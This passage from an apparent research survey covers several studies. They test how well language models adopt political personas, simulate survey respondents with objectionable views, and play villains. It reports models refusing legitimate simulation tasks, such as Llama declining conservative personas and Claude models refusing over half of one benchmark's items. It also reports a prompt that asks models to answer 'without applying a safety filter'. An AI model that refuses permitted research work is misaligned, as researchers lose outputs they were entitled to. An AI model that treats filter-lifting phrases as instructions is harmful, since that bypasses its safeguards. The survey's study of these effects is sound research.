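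The models also changed their answers to the same questions. For each pair of models, the researchers correlated the shifts on all 70 items. The average correlation was between 0.66 and 0.81 under the extreme personas, compared with 0.34 to 0.46 under the moderate ones. Using several companies' models to simulate radicals would therefore add less variety than the number of companies suggests.

### Why steering to the right looks easier

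Displacement and proximity give different pictures of this experiment. The table shows averages over the seven models for the most extreme personas.

| Persona | Displacement from default | Remaining distance to target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.76 | 7.85 |
| Economic right | 51.97 | 11.48 |
| Social libertarian | 25.50 | 27.27 |
| Social authoritarian | 49.30 | 17.09 |

Displacement here combines movement on the economic and society scales. The last column uses only the scale on which the persona has a target, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

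Right-wing personas move the models further on the economic scale (displacement), but left-wing personas bring them slightly closer to the intended extreme (proximity). Both can be true because six of the seven models start on the left. Suppose a model starts at 60 on a scale from 0 (right) to 100 (left). A right-wing persona that stops 11.48 points short of 0 has moved it 48.5 points, while a left-wing persona that stops 7.85 points short of 100 has moved it only 32, even though it ends closer to its target. An auditor who reported only displacement would conclude that the model is more compliant with right-wing prompts, when the difference reflects only where the model started.

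Bućan and colleagues apply this explanation to the whole asymmetry, but it fits the social personas less well. The authoritarian persona both moved the models further and left them closer to the target. The choice of target may partly explain this, since the society scale measures tradition against progress, and someone who wants a small state needn't be progressive.

The government scale suits these personas better, and the asymmetry appears there too. The models started close to the middle, at about 56. The extreme authoritarian persona lowered their score to about 6, a drop of 50 points out of a possible 56, while the extreme libertarian persona raised it by 29 points out of a possible 44. The starting point can't explain that difference. However, the researchers used only one description for each persona, so the authoritarian one could have been more forceful.

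The user-identity experiment fits the starting-point explanation better. Törnberg and Schimmel found that a conservative user moved the answers eight times as far as a progressive user, measured by Wasserstein distance. But the models already sided with Democrats on 70–77% of the questions, which left at most 30 points for a progressive user to add. The progressive user added 10–17 points, while the conservative user removed 28–62 of the 70–77 available. Relative to the available room, the two effects differ by much less than a factor of eight. The models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right (r = 0.80), whereas they should have moved least if a strong left-wing ideology made models resist conservative cues. With only six models, this correlation is suggestive.

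Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, report a case that starting points can't explain. They had seven open models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 fictional people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach. They then repeated the test after adding either "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description. The test's two scales run from −10 to 10.

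The right-authoritarian label moved all seven models in the intended direction on both scales. The three largest, each with at least 70 billion parameters, shifted an average of 4.7 to 5.6 points to the economic right and 6.9 to 7.2 points toward authoritarianism. The left-libertarian label moved the same models only 0.9 to 1.8 points left and 1.9 to 2.4 points toward libertarianism. One would expect a smaller shift, since the models were already mostly in the left-libertarian quadrant.

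Three of the four small models, however, moved to the economic *right* when the label was left-libertarian. Qwen2.5-7B moved 2.8 points right, compared with 1.6 points under the right-authoritarian label. In American politics, "libertarian" usually describes a supporter of free markets, and the small models may have given that word more weight than "left". All the large models moved left as intended.

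### Two positions at once

Those labels are the two familiar combinations of views. In the main experiment by Bućan and colleagues, each persona took a position on only one scale, but the models' answers tended to shift along the other scale as well. Models given left-wing personas also gave progressive answers, and very few results fell in the left-traditional or right-progressive quadrants. No prompt had asked for those combinations, which could explain why they were rare, so the researchers ran two follow-up pilots with prompts that did.

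One pilot used its own set of four personas to test the economic and society scales. Two were familiar types, a left-wing progressive and a right-wing traditionalist. The other two were the Faithful Distributist, who is economically left and socially traditional, and the Open-Market Modernist, who is economically right and socially progressive. Every model took the full questionnaire five times as each persona.

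Each persona has a target at one corner of a square 100 points wide. The table gives the average distance from the two familiar corners and from the two unusual ones. A model that stayed at the center would be 70.7 points from every corner, and a model that missed by 17 points on each scale would be 24 points from its target. The gaps are calculated from unrounded distances. Coverage is the area enclosed by a model's four average positions, as a percentage of the square.

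| Model | Coverage (%) | Familiar corners | Unusual corners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 32.9 | 24.3 | 35.6 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 32.5 | 25.4 | 36.1 | 10.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 25.7 | 31.7 | 42.0 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 | 23.2 | 31.9 | 44.8 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.7 | 43.7 | 49.5 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3 | 41.8 | 52.2 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 10.6 | 45.0 | 53.0 | 8.0 |

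All seven models got closer to the familiar corners, by 5.8 to 12.9 points. Grok, Qwen, Kimi and GPT-5 have a wide range, covering 23–33% of the square, while Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek cover only 11–13%. The answers of these last three stayed fairly close to their unsteered positions, whichever combination they were prompted for.

The other pilot combined the economic scale with the government scale, and the same models fell into the same two groups, with coverage of 31–39% and 13–15%. Six of the seven again got closer to the familiar corners (left-libertarian and right-authoritarian) than to the unusual ones, by 2.7 to 11.4 points. Grok got about equally close to both. But it had one of the largest gaps on the society scale, so this balance doesn't seem to be a general property of the model.

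The personas in this second pilot did not specify views on tradition or progress, yet each model's highest and lowest society scores were 32 to 62 points apart. The right-authoritarian persona moved every model to the traditional side, with scores from 20 to 39. The other three personas, including the authoritarian left-winger, left every model above 60, on the progressive side. The models apparently filled in the missing social views with those typical of people who hold the other two positions. Someone who wants to simulate a secular, socially liberal supporter of strong government and free markets would have to specify the social views explicitly, and even then might not get them.

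The questionnaire may explain some of this, because some of its items count toward more than one scale. An answer that moves the economic score can also move the society score, so no respondent can produce every combination of scores. A human left-wing traditionalist might also land some way from the corner, but the pilots had no human comparison group to show how far. They also used only one description per combination, so a different wording might work better.

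But this can't explain the difference between the two groups of models, because all seven answered the same items. The wide-range models reached positions well outside the range of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, so the questionnaire allowed those positions. The gap between familiar and unusual corners is harder to interpret, and testing it properly requires a questionnaire whose scales don't share items.

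### The authoritarian left

The Political Compass Test meets that condition. Its scoring rule is secret, but in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) submitted 372 random sets of answers to the test's website and worked out the weights from the resulting scores. Of the 62 propositions, 18 count only toward the economic scale, 43 count only toward the social scale, and one counts toward neither.

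They tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each persona they used 300 combinations of language (14 in total), wording, answer order and other details, at three levels of numerical precision. They measured directional agreement, the share of propositions on which the model's most probable answer points in the persona's direction. Random answers would score 0.50, as the smallest model did almost everywhere. The table averages the results for the other seven models.

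| Persona | Economic agreement | Social agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Libertarian right | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Authoritarian left | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Authoritarian right | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Unusual combinations of economic and social views weakened steering on social questions but not on economic ones. Left-wing personas gave left-wing economic answers whether they were libertarian or authoritarian, and right-wing personas did slightly better on economic questions when they were libertarian, the unusual combination. On social questions, requests for authoritarian views scored 0.67 when the persona was right-wing and 0.48 when it was left-wing. Requests for libertarian views scored 0.79 when the persona was left-wing and 0.63 when it was right-wing.

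Without a persona, 63% of the models' social answers already leaned libertarian, so the libertarian-right persona did not make them more libertarian on average. Only 37% leaned authoritarian by default, and the authoritarian-left persona raised this to 48%. Debevc and colleagues describe this as a failure to move most models in the target direction, because the share stayed at or below one half. An audit that measured only the change from the default would have counted it as successful steering, because all seven models moved toward authoritarianism, though most stopped before they reached the authoritarian side.

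Refusals don't explain the result. In a version of the test where models explained their answers, a search for refusal phrases matched only 0.04% of the authoritarian-left explanations on social items. The models often gave the persona's politics as their reason. Gemma 3 27B rejected a claim of racial superiority, citing socialist equality. It also disagreed with "an eye for an eye", arguing that crime has social causes and that offenders should be rehabilitated.

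These answers show why it is hard to say how much of the result is a failure. The questionnaire counts belief in racial superiority and in retribution as authoritarian. A committed supporter of one-party socialist rule might reject both and still be strongly authoritarian. If so, an accurate portrayal would score near the middle of the social scale and be counted as unsuccessful. But a model that portrays all left-wingers as lenient on crime would give the same answers. Telling these two explanations apart would require answers from real people who hold this combination of views.

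Debevc and colleagues also told the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". This did not consistently bring the personas closer to their targets, as it might have if safety training were the main obstacle. In 48 comparisons across models and personas, directional agreement clearly rose in 18 and clearly fell in 15. The instruction seems to have made the models more inclined to agree with whatever statement followed. It raised agreement with the racial-superiority statement by 1.32 steps on a four-point scale, and with a statement in favour of astrology by 1.20 steps.

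Bernardelle and colleagues' 200,000 fictional personas provide some indirect support for a gap on the authoritarian left. Before adding any political label, the researchers measured how much of each quadrant the personas covered. For the three largest models, coverage was lowest in the authoritarian-left quadrant (21–38%) and highest in the libertarian-left one (56–62%). The personas don't represent any real population, however, so a shortage of authoritarian left-wingers among them would produce the same result.

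### What a political label brings with it

Giving a model a political persona can also shift non-political traits that the prompt doesn't mention. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five open models personas defined by mood, occupation, personality or political stance, and assessed the output on all four. Models playing economically right-wing or socially authoritarian personas seemed less agreeable than those playing the opposite types. When a persona implied nothing about a trait, the models defaulted to being happy, conscientious and agreeable, and most defaulted to slightly left-libertarian views.

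Political personas were also less stable than most others. The researchers measured consistency with entropy, which is 0 when every response shows the same trait and 1 when responses are evenly split. For Llama 3.3 70B, entropy was 0.07 for mood, 0.23 for occupation, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for political stance. The political figure averages over all four combinations of economic and social views, so it doesn't show whether the unusual ones are less stable.

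Labels with no explicit political content can also shift political answers, though the effect varies greatly by model. Löhr and colleagues found that describing the respondent as a person of white ethnicity moved Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.61 points toward the economic right on a scale from −1 to 1. Llama 4's economic score didn't change for any of the ethnic groups they tried. With a model like this Gemini version, including ethnicity in a persona prompt for realism can also change the political views it expresses.

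### Multiple choice and free text

Nearly all of these results come from models choosing one of a few fixed answers. This makes large experiments practical and the answers easy to classify, but it may also make steering look more effective than it is. In free text, a model could write that it supports strict border control but that newcomers deserve compassion and a fair hearing. On a questionnaire, the same response becomes "agree", without the qualification. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that their format may exaggerate steerability in this way.

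Debevc and colleagues compared the two formats directly, but only 12 prompt variants per model were the same in both. In the second format, the model wrote a free-text response and then picked the answer that matched it. On the compass's scales from −10 to 10, writing first moved the results 0.65 points left and 0.72 points toward libertarianism, but neither shift was clearly different from zero. When the Qwen models also reasoned before they responded, the shifts from the multiple-choice results were 1.91 and 1.54 points. A search for qualifying phrases matched 28.6% of the explanations, but it couldn't separate real hedging from ordinary careful wording, so the amount of softening remains unknown.

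The consistency experiment suggests that the format matters more when the task doesn't call for a political opinion. Reusens and colleagues found personas most consistent in surveys, essays and social media posts, and least consistent in open conversation. When the models answered single open questions, traits specified in the persona were no more consistent than unspecified ones. This is partly because an answer to a question about music rarely reveals anyone's politics, and the researchers counted a response with no visible stance as inconsistent. A second turn of conversation helped slightly by giving the model more opportunity to express the persona.

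The language of the prompt also affects results, which English-only experiments miss. In the multilingual test by Debevc and colleagues, changing the language often shifted scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points but usually left the personas in the same order. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used prompts that favoured either government power or individual rights. These prompts changed Claude Sonnet 4's answers little in English but much more in other languages. Gemma 3 27B was easy to steer in English, Romanian and Chinese.

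## Do models soften or refuse objectionable survey answers?

Recent models rarely refuse multiple-choice survey questions about prejudice, manipulation or conspiracy theories. Their simulated respondents tend to give more socially acceptable answers than real people do, though not on every question. On misinformation, the clearest error is that models exaggerate answers rather than soften them.

Survey simulations usually give the model a respondent's background but not the objectionable view itself, so a model that gives a mild answer may have guessed the view wrong rather than softened it.

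### Manipulation, conspiracy belief and authoritarianism

The broadest evidence comes from SimBench, a benchmark of how well models reproduce human answers. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of human answers and tested 45 models on them. Four of the datasets cover attitudes that an assistant would normally avoid endorsing:

| Subject | Questions | One thing it asks | Respondents |
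|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 20 | Whether to hide your real reasons unless revealing them is useful | 73,489 volunteers on a personality-test website |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | 22 | Whether established authorities usually turn out to be right | 9,881 volunteers on the same website |
| Conspiracy belief | 9 | Whether the US government helped bring about the 9/11 attacks | 26,416 people in 20 countries |
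| Trust in science | 97 | Whether most scientists care about people's wellbeing | 71,922 people in 68 countries |

The researchers told each instruction-tuned model that it was a group of people with certain characteristics, such as users of the website, and asked what percentage of the group would choose each answer. Because the model only had to estimate percentages, it never had to voice a manipulative opinion in character. For base models, the researchers instead used the probability the model assigned to each answer.

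The score compares the model's distribution of answers, $Q$, with the human distribution, $P$, and with a uniform guess, $U$, which gives every answer the same share:

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

TVD is the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect match scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and anything further from the human answers than a uniform guess scores below 0. Hu and colleagues replaced the denominator with its average over the dataset, because the denominator would be zero when human answers are evenly split.

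The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80 overall, and most of the 45 models scored below 20. On Machiavellianism and conspiracy belief, even the leading models often scored below 0. GPT-4.1, however, scored 61.9 on right-wing authoritarianism, far above its overall 34.55. Hu and colleagues list rating how funny jokes are among the worst failures, but not trust in science. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

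Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment is the cause, because it may make models less able to simulate unusual or norm-breaking perspectives. They infer this from earlier work and from the subjects on which models did badly, but they didn't test it on these datasets. Their comparison of base and instruction-tuned models sorts questions by how divided people are, not by how objectionable the answers are. Two of the earlier experiments they cite give the idea little support. Liu and colleagues found that preference training had no consistent effect on the incongruity gap, and Senthil Kumar and colleagues tested the simulation of a weak mathematics student, who holds no objectionable view.

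### What a score below zero can mean

A model can get a negative score even when its error is modest, because a uniform guess is hard to beat when people's answers are spread evenly. Suppose that 30% of people choose the first of five answers, 25% the second and 15% each of the others. A uniform guess is then only 0.15 away from the truth, and a model that is 0.25 away scores −67. If 80% of people had chosen the same answer and 5% each of the others, a uniform guess would be 0.60 away, and a model that was 0.25 away would score +58.

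This seems to matter for the two subjects with the worst results, Machiavellianism and conspiracy belief. Hu and colleagues also ran a regression on the raw distances, pooling base and instruction-tuned models and controlling for the model and for how divided people were. The distances for these two subjects were about 0.02 smaller than for Afrobarometer, an African opinion survey that they name among the models' successes. This suggests that part of the poor score comes from how it is calculated, though the regression includes many weak models and so doesn't show how the leading ones did. The distance for the jokes was 0.11 larger than Afrobarometer's.

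The score also doesn't show the direction of a model's errors. A model that portrayed the visitors to a personality-test website as kinder than they are would get a low score, as would one that portrayed them as more scheming. For the same reason, GPT-4.1's result on authoritarianism doesn't show that it will express authoritarian views. If most of the volunteers rejected those statements, a model could score well by predicting that everyone would reject them.

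### Acceptable answers from simulated Americans

To show that models soften their answers, a study has to measure the direction of their errors. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, first posted in December 2025, does this with questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a survey of voters. The researchers created 5,441 simulated respondents, the same number as in the human data. They separately drew each one's race, age, gender, ideology, party, church attendance and two measures of interest in politics. Three models then answered ten questions as these respondents.

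For nine of the questions, the researchers labelled one answer, or one end of the scale, as socially desirable. On government help with health insurance costs, for example, "increase" was desirable and "decrease" undesirable. The desirability gap is the share of simulated respondents who chose the desirable answer minus the share of real respondents who did. For most questions with an ordered scale, it is the difference between the two groups' average positions, divided by the scale's length. A positive gap means the simulated respondents leaned further toward the desirable answer than the real ones did.

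| Model | Average gap | Average size of gap, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.224 | 0.314 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.117 | 0.178 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +0.187 | 0.198 |

GPT-4.1-mini was the most consistent, with a positive gap on every question but one. Its largest gap, +0.429, was on racial diversity. Llama 3.1 70B had the smallest average gap, partly because its errors cancelled out. It overstated support for racial diversity but understated support for gay marriage (−0.169), and its answers clustered at both extremes, while people more often chose moderate answers.

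Most of these questions concern ordinary policy, and wanting to spend less on health insurance is hardly objectionable. The desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine, so a model that leaned left would produce the same positive gap as one that avoided giving offence. The two questions on which left and right differ little are a better test. GPT-4.1-mini had a gap of +0.301 on drug addiction, which points to real social desirability bias, but −0.048 on the division of work between men and women.

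The researchers also gave GPT-4.1-mini questions from the World Values Survey for the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain, where left and right differed less. The gap was between +0.245 and +0.336 on whether having a strong leader is a good way to run a country, so the simulated Europeans were noticeably more democratic than the real ones. This is the clearest sign in the study that a model underrepresents a view its training might discourage. However, the gap on government surveillance was negative in all three countries (−0.184 to −0.309).

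People also hide unpopular opinions from interviewers, so the human answers may already be somewhat more acceptable than what people actually think. If so, a positive gap understates how far the simulation is from people's real views.

### Which rewordings helped

The same researchers tried several prompt changes, most of them borrowed from methods that make human respondents more candid. The table shows the effect of each one on the average size of the gap. Negative numbers are improvements, and an asterisk marks an effect whose 95% interval, calculated across the questions, excludes zero.

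| Change to the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third person only | −0.064* | +0.029 | −0.043* |
| Third person, with other edits to four questions | −0.065* | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Reversed question | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Instruction to be logical and objective | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042* |
| Request for sincerity, promising no judgement | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065* |

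The simplest change, asking how "this respondent" would answer instead of what "you" think, worked best and reduced the gap for two of the three models. The improvement was modest, since GPT-4.1-mini's average gap was 0.198 to begin with. The other edits, including more neutral wording and new answer labels, added little improvement that was consistent across questions.

Promising GPT-4.1-mini that nobody would judge its answers made them *more* acceptable. The researchers suggest that mentioning honesty and judgement may remind the model of being evaluated, though they didn't test this. Reversing a question was unreliable because it can change the subject. The original question on gender roles is about a man who works while a woman looks after the home. The reversed version is about a couple who share both roles, and a person can approve of both arrangements.

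Third-person wording helped on mostly the same questions in the 2024 election survey, and on the question about strong leaders in all three European countries. But it can also move answers the wrong way. Most people said the traditional division of work makes no difference, and this wording moved Llama 3.1 8B further from that answer, toward the acceptable one.

### Exaggerated believers in misinformation

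*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) found that attitudes such as trust in science made too much difference to simulated people's answers. If models softened every objectionable belief, simulated people with little trust in science would instead sound much like everyone else.

The study used three surveys covering 1,571 people. Two were from the United States, one on health and one on climate change, and the third was on pandemic politics in South Korea. Respondents had judged false claims, such as "Vaccinated individuals emit Bluetooth signals", and said whether they would share them. Models including GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast received each person's demographics, attitudes, media habits and a description of the people that person talked to. The models then answered the same questions.

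| | Health | Climate | Pandemic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of belief and sharing, people | 0.606 | 0.418 | 0.342 |
| Correlation of belief and sharing, simulated | 0.925 | 0.956 | 0.749 |
| Variation in belief explained by profile, people | 6.9% | 10.2% | 22.8% |
| Variation in belief explained by profile, simulated | 83.1% | 75.9% | 74.0% |

In the climate survey, people believed about half of the false claims but were willing to share fewer than a quarter. People share things they doubt because they find them funny or want to show which side they are on, and they keep quiet about things they believe. The simulated respondents shared the claims they believed and few others.

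The simulated respondents' beliefs were also far too predictable from their profiles. Almost all of the predictable variation came from attitudes and habits such as political leaning and social media use. Leaving out the description of a person's social circle barely affected predictions of the simulated answers, but it did affect predictions of the human ones. A search of the open training data of one model, Olmo, found passages that link several of these attitudes to misinformation. This is consistent with the models having learned a common account of who believes false claims, but doesn't prove it.

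Part of the contrast comes from the method. Choi and colleagues averaged each respondent's answers across 13 combinations of model and reasoning style before calculating these figures. Averaging removes random variation, which raises both the correlation and the share of variation that a profile can explain. A single model's answers would probably look less regular, though averaging alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between 6.9% and 83.1%.

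The error resembles the reversion to stereotype that Liu and colleagues saw with incongruous personas. Such a simulation leaves out people who trust scientists but believe one false claim about sunscreen, and people who distrust scientists but find the Bluetooth story ridiculous. However, exaggeration and softening can occur together, since a model could lower everyone's belief in false claims and still make the differences between people too large. The published distances measure how far the simulated answers were from the human ones, but not whether they expressed too much or too little belief in the claims.

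### Telling refusal, softening and ignorance apart

Refusal doesn't explain the results on SimBench, because every instruction-tuned model returned a valid set of percentages within five retries. In the misinformation study, the prompt told models never to reply "unknown", so they couldn't refuse by claiming not to know. A wrong answer therefore means either that the model has a reasonable idea of what the people it is simulating think but gives a milder answer, or that it doesn't know what they think.

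Some of the failures come from a lack of knowledge. On SimBench, larger models generally did better, and among eight models the overall score correlated very strongly (r = 0.94) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. More reasoning before answering did not meaningfully help. But a lack of general knowledge can't fully explain the poor results on manipulation and conspiracy belief, since the most knowledgeable models also did badly on them.

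Testing a model in two ways on the same question could separate a lack of knowledge about a group from a tendency to avoid expressing objectionable views. The model would estimate how many people in the group hold a belief, and would also answer as individual members. Suppose 20% of the group believes a conspiracy theory. If the model estimates 20% but only 5% of its simulated members express the belief, it has the information but doesn't reproduce it in character. If it also estimates 5%, it may lack the information, though training could also have distorted the estimate. SimBench collects only estimates from instruction-tuned models, so its low scores are at least as consistent with missing knowledge as with a tendency to avoid expressing certain views.

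According to *When Models Refuse* (Kabir, 2025), even an outright refusal can be a sign of ignorance. The study compared two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on 126 political statements. It tested each model with no persona, a liberal persona and a conservative persona, and combined each of these with no argument, liberal arguments and conservative arguments. Llama often refused to answer as a conservative, especially on contentious social topics, while Gemma seldom refused.

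Kabir looked at how each model represents politics instead of at whether Llama has stricter safety training, which would be the usual explanation. The method used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features that ideally each stand for one concept. Across the statements, 18,458 features were active in Gemma and 4,412 in Llama. The average statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. When Kabir pushed the models' internal activity in a conservative direction, Gemma gave more conservative answers, while Llama mostly refused more.

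Kabir then switched off the 71 political features that seemed most important in Gemma, and the model began to refuse on most topics. Kabir concludes that a model that can't reason from a perspective may instead give a refusal that looks like a safety measure.

The experiment shows that damaging a model's political features can produce refusals, but it is weaker evidence that Llama refuses because it lacks such features. The two autoencoders came from different projects and training data, and Llama's was trained on the base model rather than the chat version, so the feature counts aren't strictly comparable. Kabir acknowledges that switching off features may have harmed other abilities, since the altered Gemma sometimes failed to follow instructions. Switching off 71 unrelated features would show whether the refusals depended on the features being political. When the altered model failed,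 it often gave generic safety responses, which it presumably learned in post-training, so lack of knowledge and safety training could both contribute to the same refusal.

The wording of a refusal doesn't show whether a model lacks information or is avoiding the subject. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes outright refusals from answers that leave things out. One of its sample refusals includes a claim to have no access to "actual data on people" and an offer of general information instead. A model can produce the same sentence about a subject it knows well.

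### What happens when researchers drop refusals

Models once refused questions often enough to ruin a survey. *My Answer is C* (2024) gave several open models questions from the American Trends Panel and examined their written answers. The smallest Llama 2 chat model refused 51.4% of the time, and the largest less than 10%. Santurkar and colleagues had reported few refusals, but they measured the probability of each answer letter, which can miss a refusal in the text that follows. Stricter format instructions generally reduced refusals, but the resulting answers aren't necessarily accurate, because a model with no way to decline may guess or soften its answer instead.

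Discarding refusals is harmless only if they are unrelated to the answers the simulated people would have given, which is rarely the case. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024), the three models that often refused were much more likely to refuse for right-wing personas than for left-wing ones. Khorramrouz and Levy found in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* that refusals of harmful requests also varied with the gender, sexual orientation, nationality and religion of the people targeted. Neither study used surveys, but in both, refusal rates differed between groups.

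Suppose that 30% of a population agrees with a prejudiced statement and 70% disagrees. A model portrays everyone correctly, except that it refuses to answer for 60% of those who agree and 10% of those who disagree. Of 100 simulated people, 12 agree, 63 disagree and 25 give no answer. The table shows what a researcher would report on a scale where 1 means "disagree", 3 means "neutral" and 5 means "agree".

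| | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 30% | 0% | 70% | 2.20 |
| Refusals discarded | 16% | 0% | 84% | 1.64 |
| Refusals coded as neutral | 12% | 25% | 63% | 1.98 |

Discarding the refusals cuts reported prejudice almost in half, even though every answer the model gave was correct. In general, if a share $p$ agrees, and the model refuses for a share $r_a$ of those who agree and $r_d$ of those who disagree, the reported share is

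$$\hat p=\frac{p(1-r_a)}{p(1-r_a)+(1-p)(1-r_d)}$$

which equals $p$ only when the two refusal rates are the same (or when everyone holds the same view). Coding refusals as neutral gives a better average in this example but invents a moderate quarter of the population. A study of polarization would be better off with the discarded data.

A more honest approach is to report the refusal rate for each kind of persona, along with the range of possible results. In the example, the true share who agree is between 12% (if none of the missing people agree) and 37% (if all do). This range is wide, but it contains the true share, which neither of the single figures is close to.

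Researchers outside survey work face the same choice with current models. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well 20 models can simulate the environments in which AI agents act. Four Claude models accounted for all 3,696 refusals. They refused more than half of the items they received, and the refusals were concentrated in certain kinds of items. The benchmark counts each refusal as a failure, on the grounds that a simulator that gives no output is useless. With refusals removed, Claude Opus 5.5 would score 44.93%, but its refusals determined which items remained, so this score can't be compared with other models' scores.

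A benchmark can count failures, but a survey researcher still needs a population estimate. Real respondents also decline to answer. In the election study, researchers excluded such responses question by question, which removed 0.3% to 13.7% of the human answers. Some surveys record "Refused" as an answer, and a model that picks it may be accurately simulating someone who wouldn't tell an interviewer what they think. *My Answer is C* counts that choice together with cases where the model itself declines. A survey simulation should record the two separately, because only the model's own refusal is a failure to play the role.

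## Can models portray selfish, deceitful or cruel characters?

Models will play selfish, deceitful and cruel characters, but in most tests they follow these characters' profiles less closely than those of decent characters. They often make villains cruder than written rather than kinder. Playing a villain also involves more than simulating a survey respondent with an objectionable trait, because the respondent only has to pick an answer, while the villain has to scheme, lie and threaten through a whole scene.

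The main evidence comes from *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark called Moral RolePlay.

### Eight hundred characters from novels

The researchers started from CoSER, a collection of scenes from well-known novels. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro label each character with personality traits from a list of 77 and with one of four moral levels. For example, Jean Valjean of *Les Misérables*, who must decide whether to let an innocent man be convicted in his place, is a moral paragon, and Joffrey Baratheon, the sadistic boy king of *Game of Thrones*, is a villain. Only 2.6% of the characters in the filtered collection were villains, so the researchers drew a balanced test set of 800 characters, 200 from each level, from 325 scenes.

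Yi and colleagues tell the model in the prompt that it is an expert actor who will portray the named character, and that all its output must be in that character's persona and tone. They then give it the character's profile and a description of the scene before the conversation starts. They chose the acting frame so that they could distinguish a poor performance from a refusal to take the role.

A language model then acts as judge. It lists the points where the portrayal departs from the profile and gives each one a severity from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is

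$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of all the severities, $D_m$ is the largest single one, and $T$ is the number of dialogue turns the character speaks. Suppose a character speaks four times and the judge finds two lapses, with severities of 3 and 2. Then $D=5$, $D_m=3$ and $T=4$, and the score is $5-2.5-0.3+0.6=2.8$.

The last term adds to the scores of characters who speak more, because they have more chances to make mistakes. This adjustment is fairly generous, since four extra turns add 0.6, about the whole difference between paragons and villains in the results. Yi and colleagues don't report whether characters at some levels spoke more than others.

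### The largest fall comes at the egoists

The table gives the average score over 18 models, along with how often positive and negative traits occur in the profiles at each level.

| Level | Characters | Score | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons | 3.21 | 869 | 2 |
| 2 | Flawed but good | 3.14 | 521 | 89 |
| 3 | Egoists | 2.71 | 81 | 514 |
| 4 | Villains | 2.62 | 34 | 934 |

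Scores drop by 0.43 points from flawed-but-good characters to egoists, but by only 0.09 from egoists to villains. The larger drop comes where the profiles switch from mostly positive traits to mostly negative ones. If training against harmful content were the main obstacle, one would expect the larger drop to come with the villains, since egoists put their own interests first but don't necessarily wish anyone harm.

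That drop ranges from 0.24 for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning to 0.65 for Qwen3-Max. Not every model gets worse at every step, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 played flawed heroes (3.37) better than paragons (3.20).

Changing "You are playing the role" to "You are the character" in the prompt made little difference. Paragons scored 3.13 instead of 3.19, and villains 2.61 instead of 2.60. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help on average. Seven models that can run with or without it scored 2.59 on villains without it and 2.57 with it, though DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 0.11 and Qwen3-Max lost 0.15.

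### Good chatbots aren't reliably good villains

Yi and colleagues compared the villain scores with scores on Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between chatbots' answers. GLM-4.6 played villains best (2.96) but ranked tenth on Arena. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning tied for first on Arena but ranked fourteenth of 18 as a villain. Across all 18 models, the correlation between the two published scores works out to about 0.04, which is practically zero. However, the models' Arena scores were fairly close together, which can hide a relationship, so a much weaker chatbot might play villains less well.

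They also argue that models known for strong safety training, Claude in particular, lose the most when they play villains. The drop in score from paragons to villains is a better test of this than the villain score alone, because a model might play every character badly. Claude's drops are toward the high end, but not clearly larger than those of other models. They range from 0.64 to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on the model and on whether it reasons first. Grok 4 Fast drops by 0.72 without reasoning and 0.75 with it.

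### Too good, or too crude?

Yi and colleagues argue that safety training suppresses the behaviour models need to portray villains. They point out that the average penalty was 3.41 for negative traits, 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones, and that deceit and selfishness were among the hardest traits to portray in villains.

Their own case study only partly fits this. Maeve, a manipulative fairy queen, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. In the novel, she changes shape as she tries to seduce him, and he turns her away. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations, and the judge deducted 8 points. The judge deducted 16 points from Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning, which wrote a shouting match where Maeve calls Erawan an arrogant fool, and he shoves her and threatens to send her back in pieces.

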